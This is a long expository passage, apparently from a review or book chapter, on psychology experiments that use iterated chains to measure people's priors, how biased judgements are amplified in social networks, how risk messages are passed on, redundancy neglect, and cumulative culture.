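There are no statistics on how often faces look surprised, so the researchers who measured people's priors over emotions could check them only against more answers from the same people. Statistics do exist for life spans, film takings and the lengths of poems. If a chain of guesses about life spans settles on the true distribution of ages at death, it has probably measured what people know, because nothing in the experiment taught them those ages.

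### From a part to the whole

Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2006), in *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, asked students to imagine assessing an insurance case for a 39-year-old man and to predict his age at death. Other questions asked for the total takings of a film that had earned 10 million dollars so far, or the length of a poem in which a friend's favourite line was line 5. In each case the student knows the value so far, t, and has to guess the total. Bayes' rule gives

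p(total | t) ∝ p(t | total) p(total).

The prior, p(total), is how common the student thinks each total is. The likelihood, p(t | total), is the probability of coming across the man, film or poem at point t. Griffiths and Tenenbaum assume that every point is equally likely, so the likelihood is 1/total for any t up to the total and zero beyond it. For a man of 39, this rules out any lifespan under 39 years and slightly favours the shorter of the remaining ones, because a single year is a larger share of a short life. The model's prediction is the median of the posterior, the value that the true total is equally likely to exceed or fall short of.

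The right prediction depends heavily on the shape of the prior. If we ignore infant deaths, men's life spans roughly follow a bell curve with a mean of 75 years and a standard deviation of 16, so about 75 is a sensible guess for the life span of a man who is now 18, 39 or 51. For a man of 75, the guess should be a few years above his current age, and for a man of 96 it should be hardly any higher than his age.

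Film takings follow a power law, in which most films earn little and a few earn a fortune. The prior is proportional to total^(−γ), where γ sets how quickly large totals become rare. After a film has earned t, the probability that its total will exceed some amount x is (t/x)^γ. Setting this to one half gives the median,

x = 2^(1/γ) t,

so the prediction is always the same multiple of t. For real films the multiple is about 1.5, and a film that has earned 40 million dollars should end at about 60 million. Griffiths and Tenenbaum point out how absurd this rule would be for people, since a girl of 10 would die at 15 and her grandfather of 75 would live to 112.

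A third rule applies to the reigns of pharaohs. Their distribution rises to a peak and then tails off, roughly in proportion to total × e^(−total/β), with β equal to 9.34 years. The best guess is t plus a constant of about six and a half years.

The 350 students, in two groups, each made one guess about each of five quantities. The median guesses were close to the model's predictions for life spans, film takings, film running times, poem lengths, baking times for cakes and the terms of members of the US House of Representatives. The guesses about pharaohs' reigns rose with t as they should have, but were too high. When Griffiths and Tenenbaum asked 35 other students how long a typical pharaoh reigned, the median answer was 30 years, whereas the fitted distribution gives about 16. When they replaced that distribution with one based on the 30-year figure, the model's predictions came close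 to the original guesses. Perhaps the students started from the reigns of modern monarchs and didn't shorten them enough.

### Two remembered cases

In 2008 Mozer, Pashler and Homaei objected that the match appears only when the guesses of many students are combined. They proposed a much simpler model, which Lewandowsky and colleagues tested. In this model, a person remembers just a few cases, such as the ages at which some relatives died, and reports the smallest one that exceeds t. Someone who remembers 40, 80 and 84 would predict that a man of 50 will die at 80. If t exceeds every remembered case, the person adds a fixed percentage to t.

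With only two cases per person, this model reproduced the students' median guesses more closely than the Bayesian one. It works because different people remember different cases, which together resemble the real distribution. Reporting the smaller of two cases also favours smaller totals, as the likelihood does in the Bayesian model. The predictions get worse as people remember more cases, because someone who remembered the takings of every film would always find one that had earned barely more than t, and would predict that the film in question would earn almost nothing more.

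Asking each person many unconnected questions would not easily settle the dispute. Someone who remembers people dying at 14 and 36 will answer very differently from someone who remembers people dying at 70 and 89, and the experimenter doesn't know which cases each person remembers.

### Twenty guesses in a row

Lewandowsky and colleagues turned the questions into within-person chains by having the computer draw each new t at random between zero and the person's previous answer. The Bayesian model assumes that t is drawn this way, so if people sample their answers from their posterior, the distribution of those answers should converge to their prior.

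The person who remembers 40, 80 and 84 eventually answers 40 every time. Asked about a man of 61, they answer 80. The next man's age is then a random number between 0 and 80. Half the time it is below 40 and they answer 40; otherwise they answer 80 again. Once they answer 40, every later age must also be below 40, so their answer never changes. The chance that they are still answering 80 halves with each question, and after ten more questions it is about one in a thousand.

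When Bayesians sample their answers, a chain never gets stuck at one value. For the pharaohs, the sampled answer is t plus a random number of years that averages β, or 9.3. Because t is on average half the previous answer, each answer averages half the previous one plus 9.3. The answers therefore settle around a mean of 18.7 years, though they sometimes fall below three years or rise above 40. A chain seeded with 23 years should start 22 years higher than one seeded with a single year, but this gap also halves with each answer and is about two weeks by the tenth.

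The experiment had 35 participants from universities in Western Australia and Louisiana. Each answered 20 questions about each of eight quantities, mixed in random order, and never learned the true totals. Lewandowsky and colleagues counted a chain as settled once the answers no longer differed detectably between people with different seeds, which took one to four questions.

This test of convergence is weak because only about seven people shared each seed. The pharaoh chains passed it at the first question, when people told "1 year" should still have answered very differently from people told "23 years". This weakness matters little, because the main analysis uses only the last ten answers. In the pharaoh chains, for instance, the seed should have almost no influence by then.

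Lewandowsky and colleagues compared the percentiles of people's answers with those predicted by each model for six of the eight quantities. They left out telephone waiting times, because nobody knew their true distribution, and marriages, because their length differs between Australia and the United States. The table gives each model's typical error and how much a person's answer rose, on average, when t rose by one unit.

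| Quantity | Error, Bayesian model | Error, two-case model | Average rise in answer per unit of t | People with no rise, out of 35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film takings (million dollars) | 34.6 | 125.2 | 0.86 | 1 |
| Poem length (lines) | 3.6 | 2.9 | 0.65 | 3 |
| Life span (years) | 7.4 | 6.4 | 0.22 | 9 |
| Pharaoh's reign (years) | 3.3 | 16.9 | 0.82 | 3 |
| Film running time (minutes) | 10.7 | 18.6 | 0.13 | 16 |
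| Cake baking time (minutes) | 7.0 | 10.9 | 0.22 | 5 |

The average error was 11.1 for the Bayesian model and 30.1 for the two-case model. But these averages mix dollars, lines, years and minutes, and film takings dominate them. Without the films, the averages are 6.4 and 11.1. The two-case model did slightly better for poems and life spans. The Bayesian predictions had an average r² of 0.93, where 1 would mean that the two sets of percentiles lie on a straight line when plotted against each other. High values are easy to reach because the percentiles of any two distributions rise together.

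The comparison of errors gave the Bayesian model another advantage. Lewandowsky and colleagues calculated its predictions from the values of t that participants had seen, which depended on their own earlier answers. If someone's guesses were too high, the later values of t were higher too, and so were the model's predictions. The two-case model's predictions came from simulations that didn't use the participants' values of t.

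The last two columns are better evidence against the two-case model. Under that model, at least 94 per cent of people should be repeating one answer whatever t is after ten questions, or 77 per cent for films. But people's answers rose with t on average for all six quantities, and only one person's film predictions failed to rise. The 16 people whose predictions of running times failed to rise are weak evidence for or against the model, because running times follow a bell curve and even a Bayesian's answers should barely change until t approaches the mean.

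Lewandowsky and colleagues conclude that individuals know a good deal about these distributions. Their results count against any model in which a person relies on the same few cases throughout, whether they average those cases or pick one at random. But a person would answer almost exactly as a Bayesian sampler does if they remembered many cases, recalled a few new ones each time, and chose one with probability proportional to 1/total. The chains therefore can't show whether people know the shape of a distribution or simply remember many cases.

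### Accuracy and habit

A chain may settle at what people expect even if they expect the wrong thing, and some of these chains did differ from reality. Lewandowsky and colleagues found that the distributions of answers about pharaohs and film takings had the wrong spread, and that those about running times and cakes had the wrong shape. For the pharaohs, the average participant's answer was about 16.3 years plus 0.82 times t. A chain that follows this line settles at a mean of about 28 years, but the true mean is about 19. The participants made much the same mistake as the students in 2006.

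The film answers also depart from the ideal rule. The average participant's line starts at 44 million dollars for a film that has just opened and rises by only 0.86 million for each million the film takes. The ideal line starts at zero and rises by 1.5 million for each million taken. A few enormous guesses could have distorted the average, but it suggests that people know film takings less exactly than an r² of 0.99 implies.

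These chains also provide evidence about whether people sample their answers from the posterior. Someone who always predicted 1.5 times a film's takings so far would give answers averaging three quarters of the previous one, and the chain would shrink towards zero. The real film chains levelled off within about five questions, as they would if people sampled. Lewandowsky and colleagues acknowledge that they can't observe people's priors separately from how people choose an answer. They conclude only that people behave as if they had the correct prior and sampled from the posterior.

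In any within-person chain, participants may remember their earlier answers and repeat them, but here that would have made them look more like people who remembered two cases. Boredom might have made participants vary their answers, but it would not explain why the answers rose with t.

Tired participants might also drift towards the easiest answer. This is a concern for the experiments with bars and amoebae, where the expected result was the easiest to learn. Fatigue is an unlikely explanation in the prediction experiment, because the same people's answers settled into very different distributions for different quantities during the same session.

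### When someone asks the question

The assumption that t is equally likely to fall anywhere up to the total has attracted more criticism. Marcus and Davis (2013), in *How Robust Are Probabilistic Models of Higher-Level Cognition?*, argue that it is false for films and poems. Successful films earn most of their money early. *The Dark Knight* took 158 million dollars in its first three days and 533 million in all, so nobody heard that it had earned 10 million. Favourite lines of poetry are usually the first or last line of a poem, and the last line is the favourite about twice as often as the first.

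Marcus and Davis also object to judging the model by its prediction of the total. A poem with a line 67 obviously has at least 67 lines, so only the number of remaining lines needs predicting. The supplement to their article compares the students' average guesses from 2006 with two models. In one, every line is equally likely to be the favourite. The other uses a collection of readers' favourite passages from the Academy of American Poets.

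| Line quoted | Lines still to come, students' guess | Every line equally likely | Real favourite passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| 5 | 10 | 9 | 7 |
| 12 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| 32 | 8 | 11 | 2 |
| 67 | 28 | 19 | 2 |

The students' guesses are closer to the first model, but the fit is much weaker than it looked when the predictions included the lines already read. If the second model is right about favourite lines, the students were also far from optimal. Replying to other critics, Griffiths and colleagues (2012) agree that using this task to argue that people are optimal requires strong constraints on the model's assumptions.

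A chain doesn't need the assumption to be true of real poems. The computer really does choose t at random, so the chain settles at the prior if participants answer as though it does. The difficulty is that they may answer as though it doesn't. Suppose that Anna and Ben both take part in the pharaoh chains:

- Anna expects reigns to average 20 years, with a prior proportional to total × e^(−total/10). She assumes that she is equally likely to hear about a pharaoh at any point in his reign, so her likelihood is 1/total.
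- Ben expects reigns to average 30 years, with a prior proportional to total² × e^(−total/10). He assumes that history books mostly mention pharaohs late in their reigns, and his likelihood is 2t/total².

When Anna and Ben multiply prior by likelihood, the powers of the total cancel, and both get a posterior proportional to e^(−total/10) for totals above t. If both answer by sampling from this posterior, their answers to every question will have the same distribution, and both chains will settle at an average of 20 years. That matches Anna's expectation but is ten years below Ben's. More answers could not tell the two apart, so an experimenter would have to find out separately how they think the questions arise, or tell them how the computer chooses t and make sure they believe it.

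### The strength of causes

People also can't see the strength of a cause. A gardener can count how many plants flower with and without a fertiliser, but some of the fertilised plants would have flowered anyway. The strength of the fertiliser is the probability that it makes a plant flower when nothing else has. Real statistics don't exist for most causes, so a chain would be more useful here than for life spans.

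Yeung and Griffiths (2015), in *Identifying expectations about the strength of causal relationships*, ran such chains with 432 people. Participants imagined working for a biotechnology company that tests whether proteins switch genes on. On each trial they saw how many of 16 DNA fragments had the gene switched on without the protein, and how many of another 16 did with it. They then estimated two strengths using a slider from 0 to 100. One was b, the strength of all the background causes together, and the other was c, the strength of the protein. The computer used the two estimates to generate the next pair of samples. It gave a fragment without the protein a probability b of having the gene on, and a fragment with the protein a probability of

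1 − (1 − b)(1 − c).

If someone answered 20 and 50, the probabilities would be 0.2 and 0.6, and the next samples would contain about three and ten fragments with the gene on. Half of the participants judged proteins that switch genes off, for which the second probability is b(1 − c). Everyone completed four chains of 12 steps, starting from strengths of 30 or 70 for each cause.

Researchers had previously chosen the prior by assumption. Some used a flat prior, which treats all strengths as equally probable. Lu and colleagues (2008) argued that people expect causes to be few and strong, so that either the protein or the background does nearly all the work. For causes that produce an effect, they wrote this as

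p(b, c) ∝ e^(−5(b + 1 − c)) + e^(−5(1 − b + c)).

Under this "sparse and strong" prior, the combination of a protein that always works and a background that never does is about 74 times as probable as two causes that always work.

The results matched neither assumption. By the third step, people's estimates of the protein's strength no longer depended on the seed, and at the end of the chains they averaged about 80 out of 100. People expected a strong protein whether or not the background was strong. They also gave extra probability to strengths near 0 and 100, as if they expected causes to work either always or never.

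The measured prior for the background was less satisfactory, because it still partly reflects the values that seeded the chains. For proteins that switch genes on, chains seeded with a background strength of 30 ended at an average of 40, and chains seeded with 70 ended at 59. Yeung and Griffiths calculated that if people had a flat prior, the chains would need about 30 steps to settle, or 120 trials for all four, and feared that so many trials would bore participants.

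To test the measured prior, Yeung and Griffiths asked another 432 people to judge the strength of proteins in 810 combinations of samples. They spread these evenly over the plausible range, because earlier researchers had often picked cases that suited the theories they were comparing. A Bayesian model missed people's average judgements by 13.5 points out of 100 with the measured prior, 16.7 with the flat prior and 21.6 with the sparse and strong prior. The flat prior did nearly as well as the measured one, and the sparse and strong prior made its most accurate predictions when the researchers weakened it until it was almost flat. The clearer finding is that people in this task did not expect a single cause to produce the whole effect.

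Unlike the amoeba experiment, this test measured the prior with one group of people and checked it with another. But both groups read the same story and answered with the same kind of slider. If people tend to push sliders towards the ends, that habit would look like a belief in all-or-nothing causes in the chains, and the model would then predict the second group's answers better.

In a within-person chain, there is also a risk that someone who has just judged several proteins to be strong will see samples generated from those judgements and conclude that the proteins in this experiment are strong. Yeung and Griffiths addressed this in a third experiment, with 360 people. The instructions reminded participants three times that every trial involved a new cause and a new effect. The experiment used four other stories: machines that detect a special kind of pencil lead, allergy medicines that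 upset people's hormones, music that made dogs wag their tails, and psychics who tried to make molecules emit light. Zhu and Griffiths (2024) later gave these stories to GPT-4 in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*.

People again expected strong causes in all four stories. They came closest to expecting all-or-nothing causes for the lead detectors, followed by the medicines, the dogs and the psychics. Yeung and Griffiths had predicted this order, although adjacent stories did not differ statistically significantly. The researchers then used these priors to predict the earlier judgements about proteins. The prior from the dog story had an error of 10.6 points and the one from the psychic story 11.4, so even the psychic prior did better than the prior from the protein story itself. The clearer instructions may have helped. Yeung and Griffiths suggest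 that the expectation of a strong cause, common to all the stories, matters more than the details of any one story.

It is also unclear where this expectation comes from, since it seems unlikely that most participants believed psychics could make molecules emit light. They may have reasoned that a researcher would not ask about a cause unless it had an effect. If so, the chains measured what people expect of causes that someone has chosen to test.

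## Do biased judgements grow stronger as they are passed on?

In the chains about proteins and pharaohs, everything a participant learned after the first question came from an earlier answer. In ordinary life, people usually have more information. Someone choosing a restaurant, for example, can read the menu and see how many other people have gone in. An experimenter can reproduce this by showing every generation some fresh evidence along with the previous generation's judgements of it.

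The theorem about chains of Bayesian learners assumes that learners get no outside evidence, so it doesn't apply to this design. Fresh evidence might correct a shared bias at every step, but people might also inherit the bias from other people's judgements and add their own to it. If the bias ends up stronger than in people who judge the same evidence alone, this is called bias amplification.

### Dots and bonuses

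In *Resampling reduces bias amplification in experimental social networks*, Hardy, Thompson and colleagues (2023) showed people 100 blue and green dots for one second and asked which colour had more. The split was never more uneven than 52 to 48. Each right answer earned 50 points. Some participants also earned a point for every dot of one colour, say green. They received these points whatever they answered, so choosing green earned them nothing extra. The researchers still expected them to favour green, because people tend to see what they would like to be true, which psychologists call motivated perception.

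Each condition had ten networks, each with eight waves of eight people. Before each display, and again while answering, participants in one condition saw how many of the eight people in the previous wave had chosen the more popular colour. Participants in the other condition judged the same displays alone. The first people to see social information saw the answers of eight people who had worked alone. The researchers recruited 2,619 people and analysed data from 2,400. The rest were spares, recruited so that slow participants wouldn't hold up a wave.

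People working alone chose the colour they were paid for on 56.2 per cent of trials, and people in networks on 61.8 per cent. Accuracy rose too, from 60.8 to 64.6 per cent. The paid colour was in the majority on exactly half of the displays, so these four figures are enough to work out what happened on each kind of display:

| Trials on which people chose the paid colour (per cent) | Alone | In a network |
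|---|---|---|
| Paid colour in the majority (right answer) | 67.0 | 76.4 |
| Paid colour in the minority (wrong answer) | 45.4 | 47.2 |
| All displays | 56.2 | 61.8 |

The networks helped people when the truth agreed with their bias and slightly misled them when it didn't. Hardy and colleagues report the same pattern in an exploratory analysis. Other participants, who received no colour bonus, were also more accurate in networks (65.4 per cent) than alone (60.4 per cent). The researchers had assigned these participants a colour without telling them. They chose that colour 52.6 per cent of the time alone and 51.2 per cent in networks, so the networks did not create a bias towards it.

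The way this experiment displayed other people's answers was very artificial. Each network contained equal numbers of people paid for green and for blue, but the software showed each answer as if the person who gave it had been paid for the same colour as the viewer. If six of the previous eight people had chosen the colour they were paid for, someone paid for blue saw that six people had chosen blue. To each participant, the others therefore seemed to share their bias.

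### Why bias and accuracy can rise together

In the researchers' model, each participant uses Bayes' rule to combine their own bias, the evidence in the display and the choices of earlier participants. The bias, β, is the logarithm of the odds they give to green before seeing anything. The display's evidence adds γ to these log odds. Of the n earlier participants, k chose green.

To use this number, the participant has to assume something about how reliable the others are. In the model, they assume that each person was right with probability 1 − ε, independently of the rest. Every vote for green then multiplies the odds by (1 − ε)/ε, and every vote for blue divides them by the same amount. There are k votes one way and n − k the other, so together they multiply the odds by

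((1 − ε)/ε)^(2k − n).

The logarithm of this is α(k − n/2), where α = 2 log((1 − ε)/ε). Adding the three parts gives

log [P(green) / P(blue)] = α(k − n/2) + γ + β.

The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns log odds back into a probability. If each of the n people in the next wave chooses green with that probability, the number who do so in wave t is

kₜ ~ Binomial(n, logistic(α(kₜ₋₁ − n/2) + γ + β)).

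This is a Markov chain, like the chains of learners.

Suppose that n is 8, α is 0.3, β is 0.2 and the display is perfectly even, so that γ is 0. Someone working alone chooses green with probability logistic(0.2), which is 0.55. On average 4.4 of the first eight people choose green. If we replace k by this average, people in the next wave have log odds of 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.32 and choose green with probability 0.58. The following waves reach 0.60 and 0.61, and the process settles near 0.62, where

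p = logistic(2.4(p − 0.5) + 0.2).

In the full model k varies by chance, which lowers the long-run average slightly, to about 0.61.

An even display gives nobody any reason to choose green, so the earlier answers contain no information about the display. A participant who understood this would ignore them and stay at 0.55. The participants in the model count the bias twice, because they have it themselves and then mistake its effect on other people for evidence. They also overlook that the eight people they watch all saw the same earlier answers.

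The evidence from the display, γ, enters the formula in the same way as β. A faint impression that there are more green dots therefore accumulates over the waves just as a wish for green dots does, which is why accuracy can rise along with bias. The two reinforce each other when they favour the same colour and partly cancel when they conflict, much as in the table.

In the model, a small bias's distance from one half grows only by a factor of 1/(1 − nα/4), which is 2.5 in the example. But if α is above 0.5 in groups of eight, a network tends to lock on to whichever colour happens to get ahead, even if nobody is biased. Hardy and colleagues fitted the model to the experiment and estimated α at 0.232. Participants therefore treated each earlier answer as if it had a 53 per cent chance of being right, although people working alone were right 61 per cent of the time. If they had trusted one another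 as much as that accuracy seemed to justify, α would have been almost 0.9, well into the range where networks lock on to one colour.

A rough calculation from the lone participants' results and an α of 0.232 predicts that people in networks would choose the colour they were paid for about 59 per cent of the time and be right about 67 per cent of the time, but the real networks were more biased and less accurate. The researchers' own estimate of β was also higher in networks (0.371) than for people working alone (0.268), though the margins of error overlap slightly. Something besides the double counting may have made people in networks lean further towards the colour they were paid for.

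### Reweighting what people see

If people take biased answers at face value, one remedy is to change which answers they see. Hardy and colleagues borrowed a method from statistics called importance sampling, which corrects a sample drawn from the wrong population by giving more weight to whatever is under-represented in it. The weight of an answer is

w ∝ p / q,

where q is the probability that this particular person would give the answer and p is the probability that someone with the population's average bias would.

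Suppose everyone in a network has a bias of 0.5 towards green and the display is evenly split between green and blue. Each person chooses green with probability 0.62, compared with 0.5 for an unbiased person. A green answer gets a weight of 0.5/0.62, or 0.80, and a blue answer gets 0.5/0.38, or 1.32. If six of the eight people chose green, the green answers have 64 per cent of the total weight instead of 75 per cent. The computer then draws eight answers at random according to these weights, so the next person sees about five green answers on average.

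The computer estimates each person's bias from all of that person's answers, and the evidence in each display from everyone's answers to it, so it doesn't need to be given the right answer. The method still requires a standard for what counts as unbiased. Here the researchers could assume an average bias of zero because they had paid equal numbers of people for each colour. If a whole population shared a bias, the method would pull each network towards it.

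In the second experiment, everyone in a network was paid for the same colour, so the software no longer had to translate any answers. The third had just two waves and made matters worse on purpose. The more biased a person in the first wave was, the more likely the computer was to pass on their answers, so that strongly biased members had more influence. The table shows how often people chose the paid colour, in per cent:

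| Experiment | People | Alone | In a network | In a reweighted network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,400 | 56.2 | 61.8 | not tested |
| 2 | 2,464 | 54.0 | 56.7 | 54.5 |
| 3 | 960 | 52.7 | 57.6 | 54.0 |

Reweighting removed most of the amplification in both experiments, with no detectable loss of accuracy. In the second experiment, people were right 57.4 per cent of the time alone, 63.0 per cent in ordinary networks and 62.1 per cent in reweighted ones. Amplification was half as large as in the first experiment. The benefit of being in a network was also more even than in the first experiment, because people became more accurate even on displays where the paid colour was in the minority, from about 53 to 56 per cent.

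Participants in the reweighted networks saw a tally that could differ from the real one, such as six votes for green when there had been seven. A social media company could not honestly report a false count, but it could use the weights to decide which real posts to show first. Hardy and colleagues have this application in mind, but they did not test whether people respond to a selection of posts as they do to a count. They also simulated networks of up to 256 people in which a few members had many followers, and reweighting reduced amplification in those too. The simulated people behaved according to the model, so this shows that the method can work in more complicated networks, provided people behave there as they did in the laboratory.

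### Risks that people talk about

Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015), in *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, studied how people pass on information about a subject that could worry them, the antibacterial agent triclosan. The first person in each of 15 chains spent 18 minutes reading six media articles about its benefits and harms, then discussed it freely with a second person for as long as they liked. The second person then talked to a third, and so on for up to ten people.

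In a typical chain, the first conversation contained 30 pieces of information and the last contained only three, all distorted. Chains also drifted to different topics, with one ending on Greenpeace protests and another on breastfeeding. The tone of the conversations lasted longer than the facts. According to the researchers' fitted curves, the number of positive statements about triclosan had fallen by the tenth conversation to about 11 per cent of its level in the first, while the number of negative statements had fallen to 24 per cent.

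Moussaïd and colleagues describe how a conversation affects the listener with a simple rule,

new concern = old concern + s × (share of negative statements − old concern),

where both concern and the share run from 0 to 1. They estimated s at 0.45. A person whose concern is 0.4 and who hears four negative statements for every positive one should therefore move to 0.58. People who were more concerned after the experiment had also tended to drop more of the positive statements when they passed the message on, but the correlation was weak, at 0.25.

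The researchers conclude that people altered the message to fit their preconceptions. Their evidence for these preconceptions is indirect. Hardly anyone had heard of triclosan, so they asked how worried people were about chemicals in food and cosmetics. They also had no comparison group in which each person retold the message repeatedly without passing it on, so the growing share of negative statements might come from how individuals remember such articles.

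In simulations of longer chains, messages became almost entirely positive or almost entirely negative after 50 retellings, even when the first message was balanced and people had only a slight leaning. This result depends on how the simulated people edit messages. Someone with a concern of 0.6 adds negative statements more often than they remove them, and removes positive statements more often than they add them. If everybody in a chain does this, eventually no positive statements will be left. Real people with a concern of 0.6 might instead aim for a message that is 60 per cent negative, in which case the messages would settle at that level.

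A later experiment gives some reason to doubt that each retelling makes a message more alarming. Popovic, Bentele and colleagues (2020), in *Acute Stress Reduces the Social Amplification of Risk Perception*, had people read articles about triclosan and write a message about it to someone else. Of the statements that took a side, 81 per cent were negative in the articles and about 77 per cent were negative in the control group's messages, so the messages were slightly less one-sided. The control group still became more worried after reading the articles, with an s of 0.43, close to the earlier estimate. The researchers first put other participants under stress by making them speak and do mental arithmetic in front of an audience, and the articles affected these participants less, with an s of 0.23.

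The subject may also matter. Jagiello and Hills (2018), in *Bad News Has Wings*, ran 14 chains of eight people who wrote messages about either nuclear energy or food additives, starting from balanced articles. Overall, 74 per cent of the statements that took a side were negative in the nuclear chains and 65 per cent in the food chains. The negative share rose significantly along the nuclear chains but not along the food chains. However, a direct test found no significant difference between the two trends, which weakens the evidence that the subject matters.

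Jagiello and Hills also gave some participants in sixth position the original, balanced articles to read along with the message. This made their own messages more accurate, and distortions fell from 61 to 20 per cent. In the nuclear chains, however, their messages were still more negative than those at the start of the chain. They were also not significantly less negative than the messages of people who had seen no articles, though with seven chains on each topic, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate improvement.

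Chains don't always exaggerate danger. In *Collective communication and behaviour in response to uncertain 'Danger' in network experiments*, participants could tell their neighbours in a network that a disaster was coming or that they were safe. False reassurances spread faster than true warnings. *Individual and collective learning in groups facing danger* reports that this changed with experience. False reassurances travelled further than true warnings in the first round in which disaster struck, but true warnings travelled further in later rounds.

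### Counting the same evidence twice

Economists have studied a similar problem in people who have no built-in bias. They ask whether people notice that the opinions around them rest on the same few facts. If two friends recommend a restaurant because both read the same review, their two recommendations are worth little more than one. Economists use the term "redundancy neglect" for the failure to allow for this.

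*Information redundancy neglect versus overconfidence* (Angrisani, Guarino and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment in which students, in sequences of four or ten, took turns to state the value of a good that was equally likely to be worth 0 or 100. Each received a private signal, a green or red ball, that was right 70 per cent of the time, and could see all the earlier statements but not the earlier signals. The payment rewarded people for stating their true belief, so someone who was 70 per cent sure that the good was worth 100 should have said 70. From the second person on, everyone made one statement before seeing their own ball and another after, so the researchers could measure separately what people learned from others and from their own signal.

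The ideal strategy is simply to start from the previous person's final statement, which already contains everything that came before, and adjust it for one's own signal. A person who neglects redundancy instead treats each earlier statement as if it came from one signal alone. The first signal then counts once through the first person's statement, again through the second person's, and so on. From the third person onward, this count doubles with each new person, reaching 256 by the tenth.

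Suppose that the first three people in a sequence see a green ball, a red ball and another red ball. The fourth person has to state a value before seeing a ball:

| How the fourth person reasons | Weight of the three signals | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| Ideally | 1, 1, 1 | 30 |
| Neglecting redundancy | 4, 2, 1 | 70 |
| As the students typically did | about 0.49 each | 40 |

The students gave others' early and late signals the same weight, about half of what it should have been (95 per cent confidence interval 0.33 to 0.71), so they did not overcount. They gave their own signal a weight of about 1, the correct weight. This was not simply because their own signal came last, since 30 other students who saw a whole series of signals themselves gave them all roughly the correct weight. Angrisani and colleagues call this overconfidence, meaning that people trusted themselves to read a signal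 properly but doubted whether others had. The doubt was largely unnecessary, since students moved in the wrong direction after seeing a ball only 6 per cent of the time.

In the dots experiment, participants also gave other people's judgements too little weight, and their bias still grew. These results are compatible. The errors in the students' signals were independent and tended to cancel out, so distrusting others mainly slowed learning. The dot judgements were all biased in the same direction, so giving them even a little weight added to the bias.

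Other experiments have found overcounting where it is harder to trace who learned what from whom. In *An Experiment On Social Mislearning*, Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker (2018) asked people to estimate the sum of everyone's signals so far. When participants moved one at a time, 75 per cent correctly added their own signal to the last estimate. When four people moved at once, participants often needed to subtract some of the earlier estimates, but few did. Later estimates became far too extreme, and on average people would have earned substantially more by ignoring everyone else.

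Dasaratha and He (2019), in *An Experiment on Network Density and Sequential Learning*, varied how many earlier guesses people could see. They arranged 1,040 people in sequences of 40 and asked each to guess which of two states was true. Using only their own signal, people could be right 69.2 per cent of the time. In sparse networks, where participants had a one in four chance of seeing any given earlier guess, the last eight people did 8.7 percentage points better than that. In dense networks, where the chance was three in four, the last eight did only 4.1 points better. A perfectly rational person that late in a dense sequence would have been right at least 96.8 per cent of the time.

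More information thus made people less accurate, as expected if they were counting the first few guesses repeatedly. To check this explanation, Dasaratha and He ran a version in which the first 32 people saw only their own signals, so their guesses were independent. In this version, the last eight people did better when they saw more guesses. They were right 72.5 per cent of the time, compared with 68.2 per cent when they saw fewer.

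Together, these experiments suggest that people can allow for repeated information if they can work out where it came from. The students who stated values could see every belief, in order and on a fine scale, whereas the participants who judged dots saw only a tally and could not tell how far other people, or a bonus, had influenced the eight people it counted.

### Opinion outside the laboratory

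The effects in the dots experiments were small, between three and six percentage points, and it would be a mistake to apply these figures to political opinion or health scares. In the model, the size of the effect depends heavily on how much people trust each other, represented by α. With eight visible judgements and the fitted α of 0.232, a very small bias nearly doubles. If α were 0.4, it would grow fivefold. If people gave each judgement the same weight as in the experiment, 18 visible judgements would be enough for a group to settle on one answer. A social media post may display thousands of approvals, and people presumably give each one much less weight than one of eight judgements, but these experiments don't measure how much less.

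There are also reasons to expect less amplification in ordinary life. People often know who is speaking and what that person would like to be true, and they can discount the opinion accordingly. *Sensitivity to Shared Information in Social Learning* (Whalen, Griffiths and Buchsbaum, 2018) found that learners consider whether their informants share the same information. *Treasure Hunt*, a field experiment on learning through conversation, found that information travelled at most two steps from its source. The results best fitted the idea that people remember where they heard something and so avoid counting it twice. If most information stops after two steps, a bias that needs several rounds to build up has little chance to grow.

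*Echo Chambers and Homophily in the Diffusion of Risk Information* cites one-click sharing as one reason why messages about risks spread so widely online. A shared post keeps its wording, so the loss of detail in the triclosan conversations is a poor guide to online sharing. What people choose to share probably matters more, which makes the third dots experiment the closest comparison. After seeing just one round of a selection of answers that favoured the most biased contributors, its participants were 4.9 points more biased than people working alone.

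The biggest difference may be the bias itself. A bonus of a few cents creates a preference that lasts for minutes and doesn't affect anyone's friendships. Hardy and colleagues accept that changing what people see may have less effect on beliefs tied to people's identity and experience. Such beliefs might be harder to amplify for the same reason, or people might amplify them further because they place more trust in others who share them. To find out, researchers would need to know what people would have thought on their own. In the laboratory they can ask participants who have seen nobody else's answers, but on most public questions it is hard to find anyone who hasn't already heard what other people think.

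## Can people in a chain improve on what they inherit?

Boats and medicines have improved over many generations, a kind of progress that researchers call cumulative culture, or the cultural ratchet. The theorem about chains of learners seems to leave no room for it, because if a long chain ends at its members' prior expectations, the last learner knows no more than the first did before the first lesson. *Experimental assessment of capacities for cumulative culture* cites four requirements for cumulative culture: someone changes a behaviour or a product, others learn the new version, it works better than the old one, and further rounds bring further improvement.

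But the theorem doesn't cover learners with evidence of their own, and a boatbuilder can see whether the boat floats.

### Examples and beliefs

In *Iterated Learning and the Cultural Ratchet*, Beppu and Griffiths (2009) studied chains in which learners also observe the world for themselves. They compared passing on examples, which look just like observations of the world, with passing on beliefs, meaning how probable the learner considers each hypothesis.

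Passing on examples achieves little. If every learner sees the same evidence e, their shared prior changes from p(h) to p(h | e). The theorem then applies with this new prior, so the chain settles at p(h | e), which is what a person would believe after seeing e without any teacher.

The result is much the same if each learner also sees fresh evidence. In the earlier example, learners gave hypothesis A a prior of 0.7 and B a prior of 0.3, and signals were right four times in five. Suppose B is true and each learner gets one signal from the world and one from the previous learner. In the long run, learners adopt B 50 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for someone with one signal from the world and no teacher.

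When learners pass on beliefs, each one's posterior becomes the next one's prior. A *b* from the world multiplies the odds on B by four, and an *a* divides them by four. If eight of the first ten learners see *b* and two see *a*, the tenth puts the odds on B at 3/7 × 4⁶, or about 1,755 to 1. That learner has made only one observation but knows as much as someone who made all ten. The chain uses the original prior only once, whereas learners who receive examples apply their own prior again in every generation.

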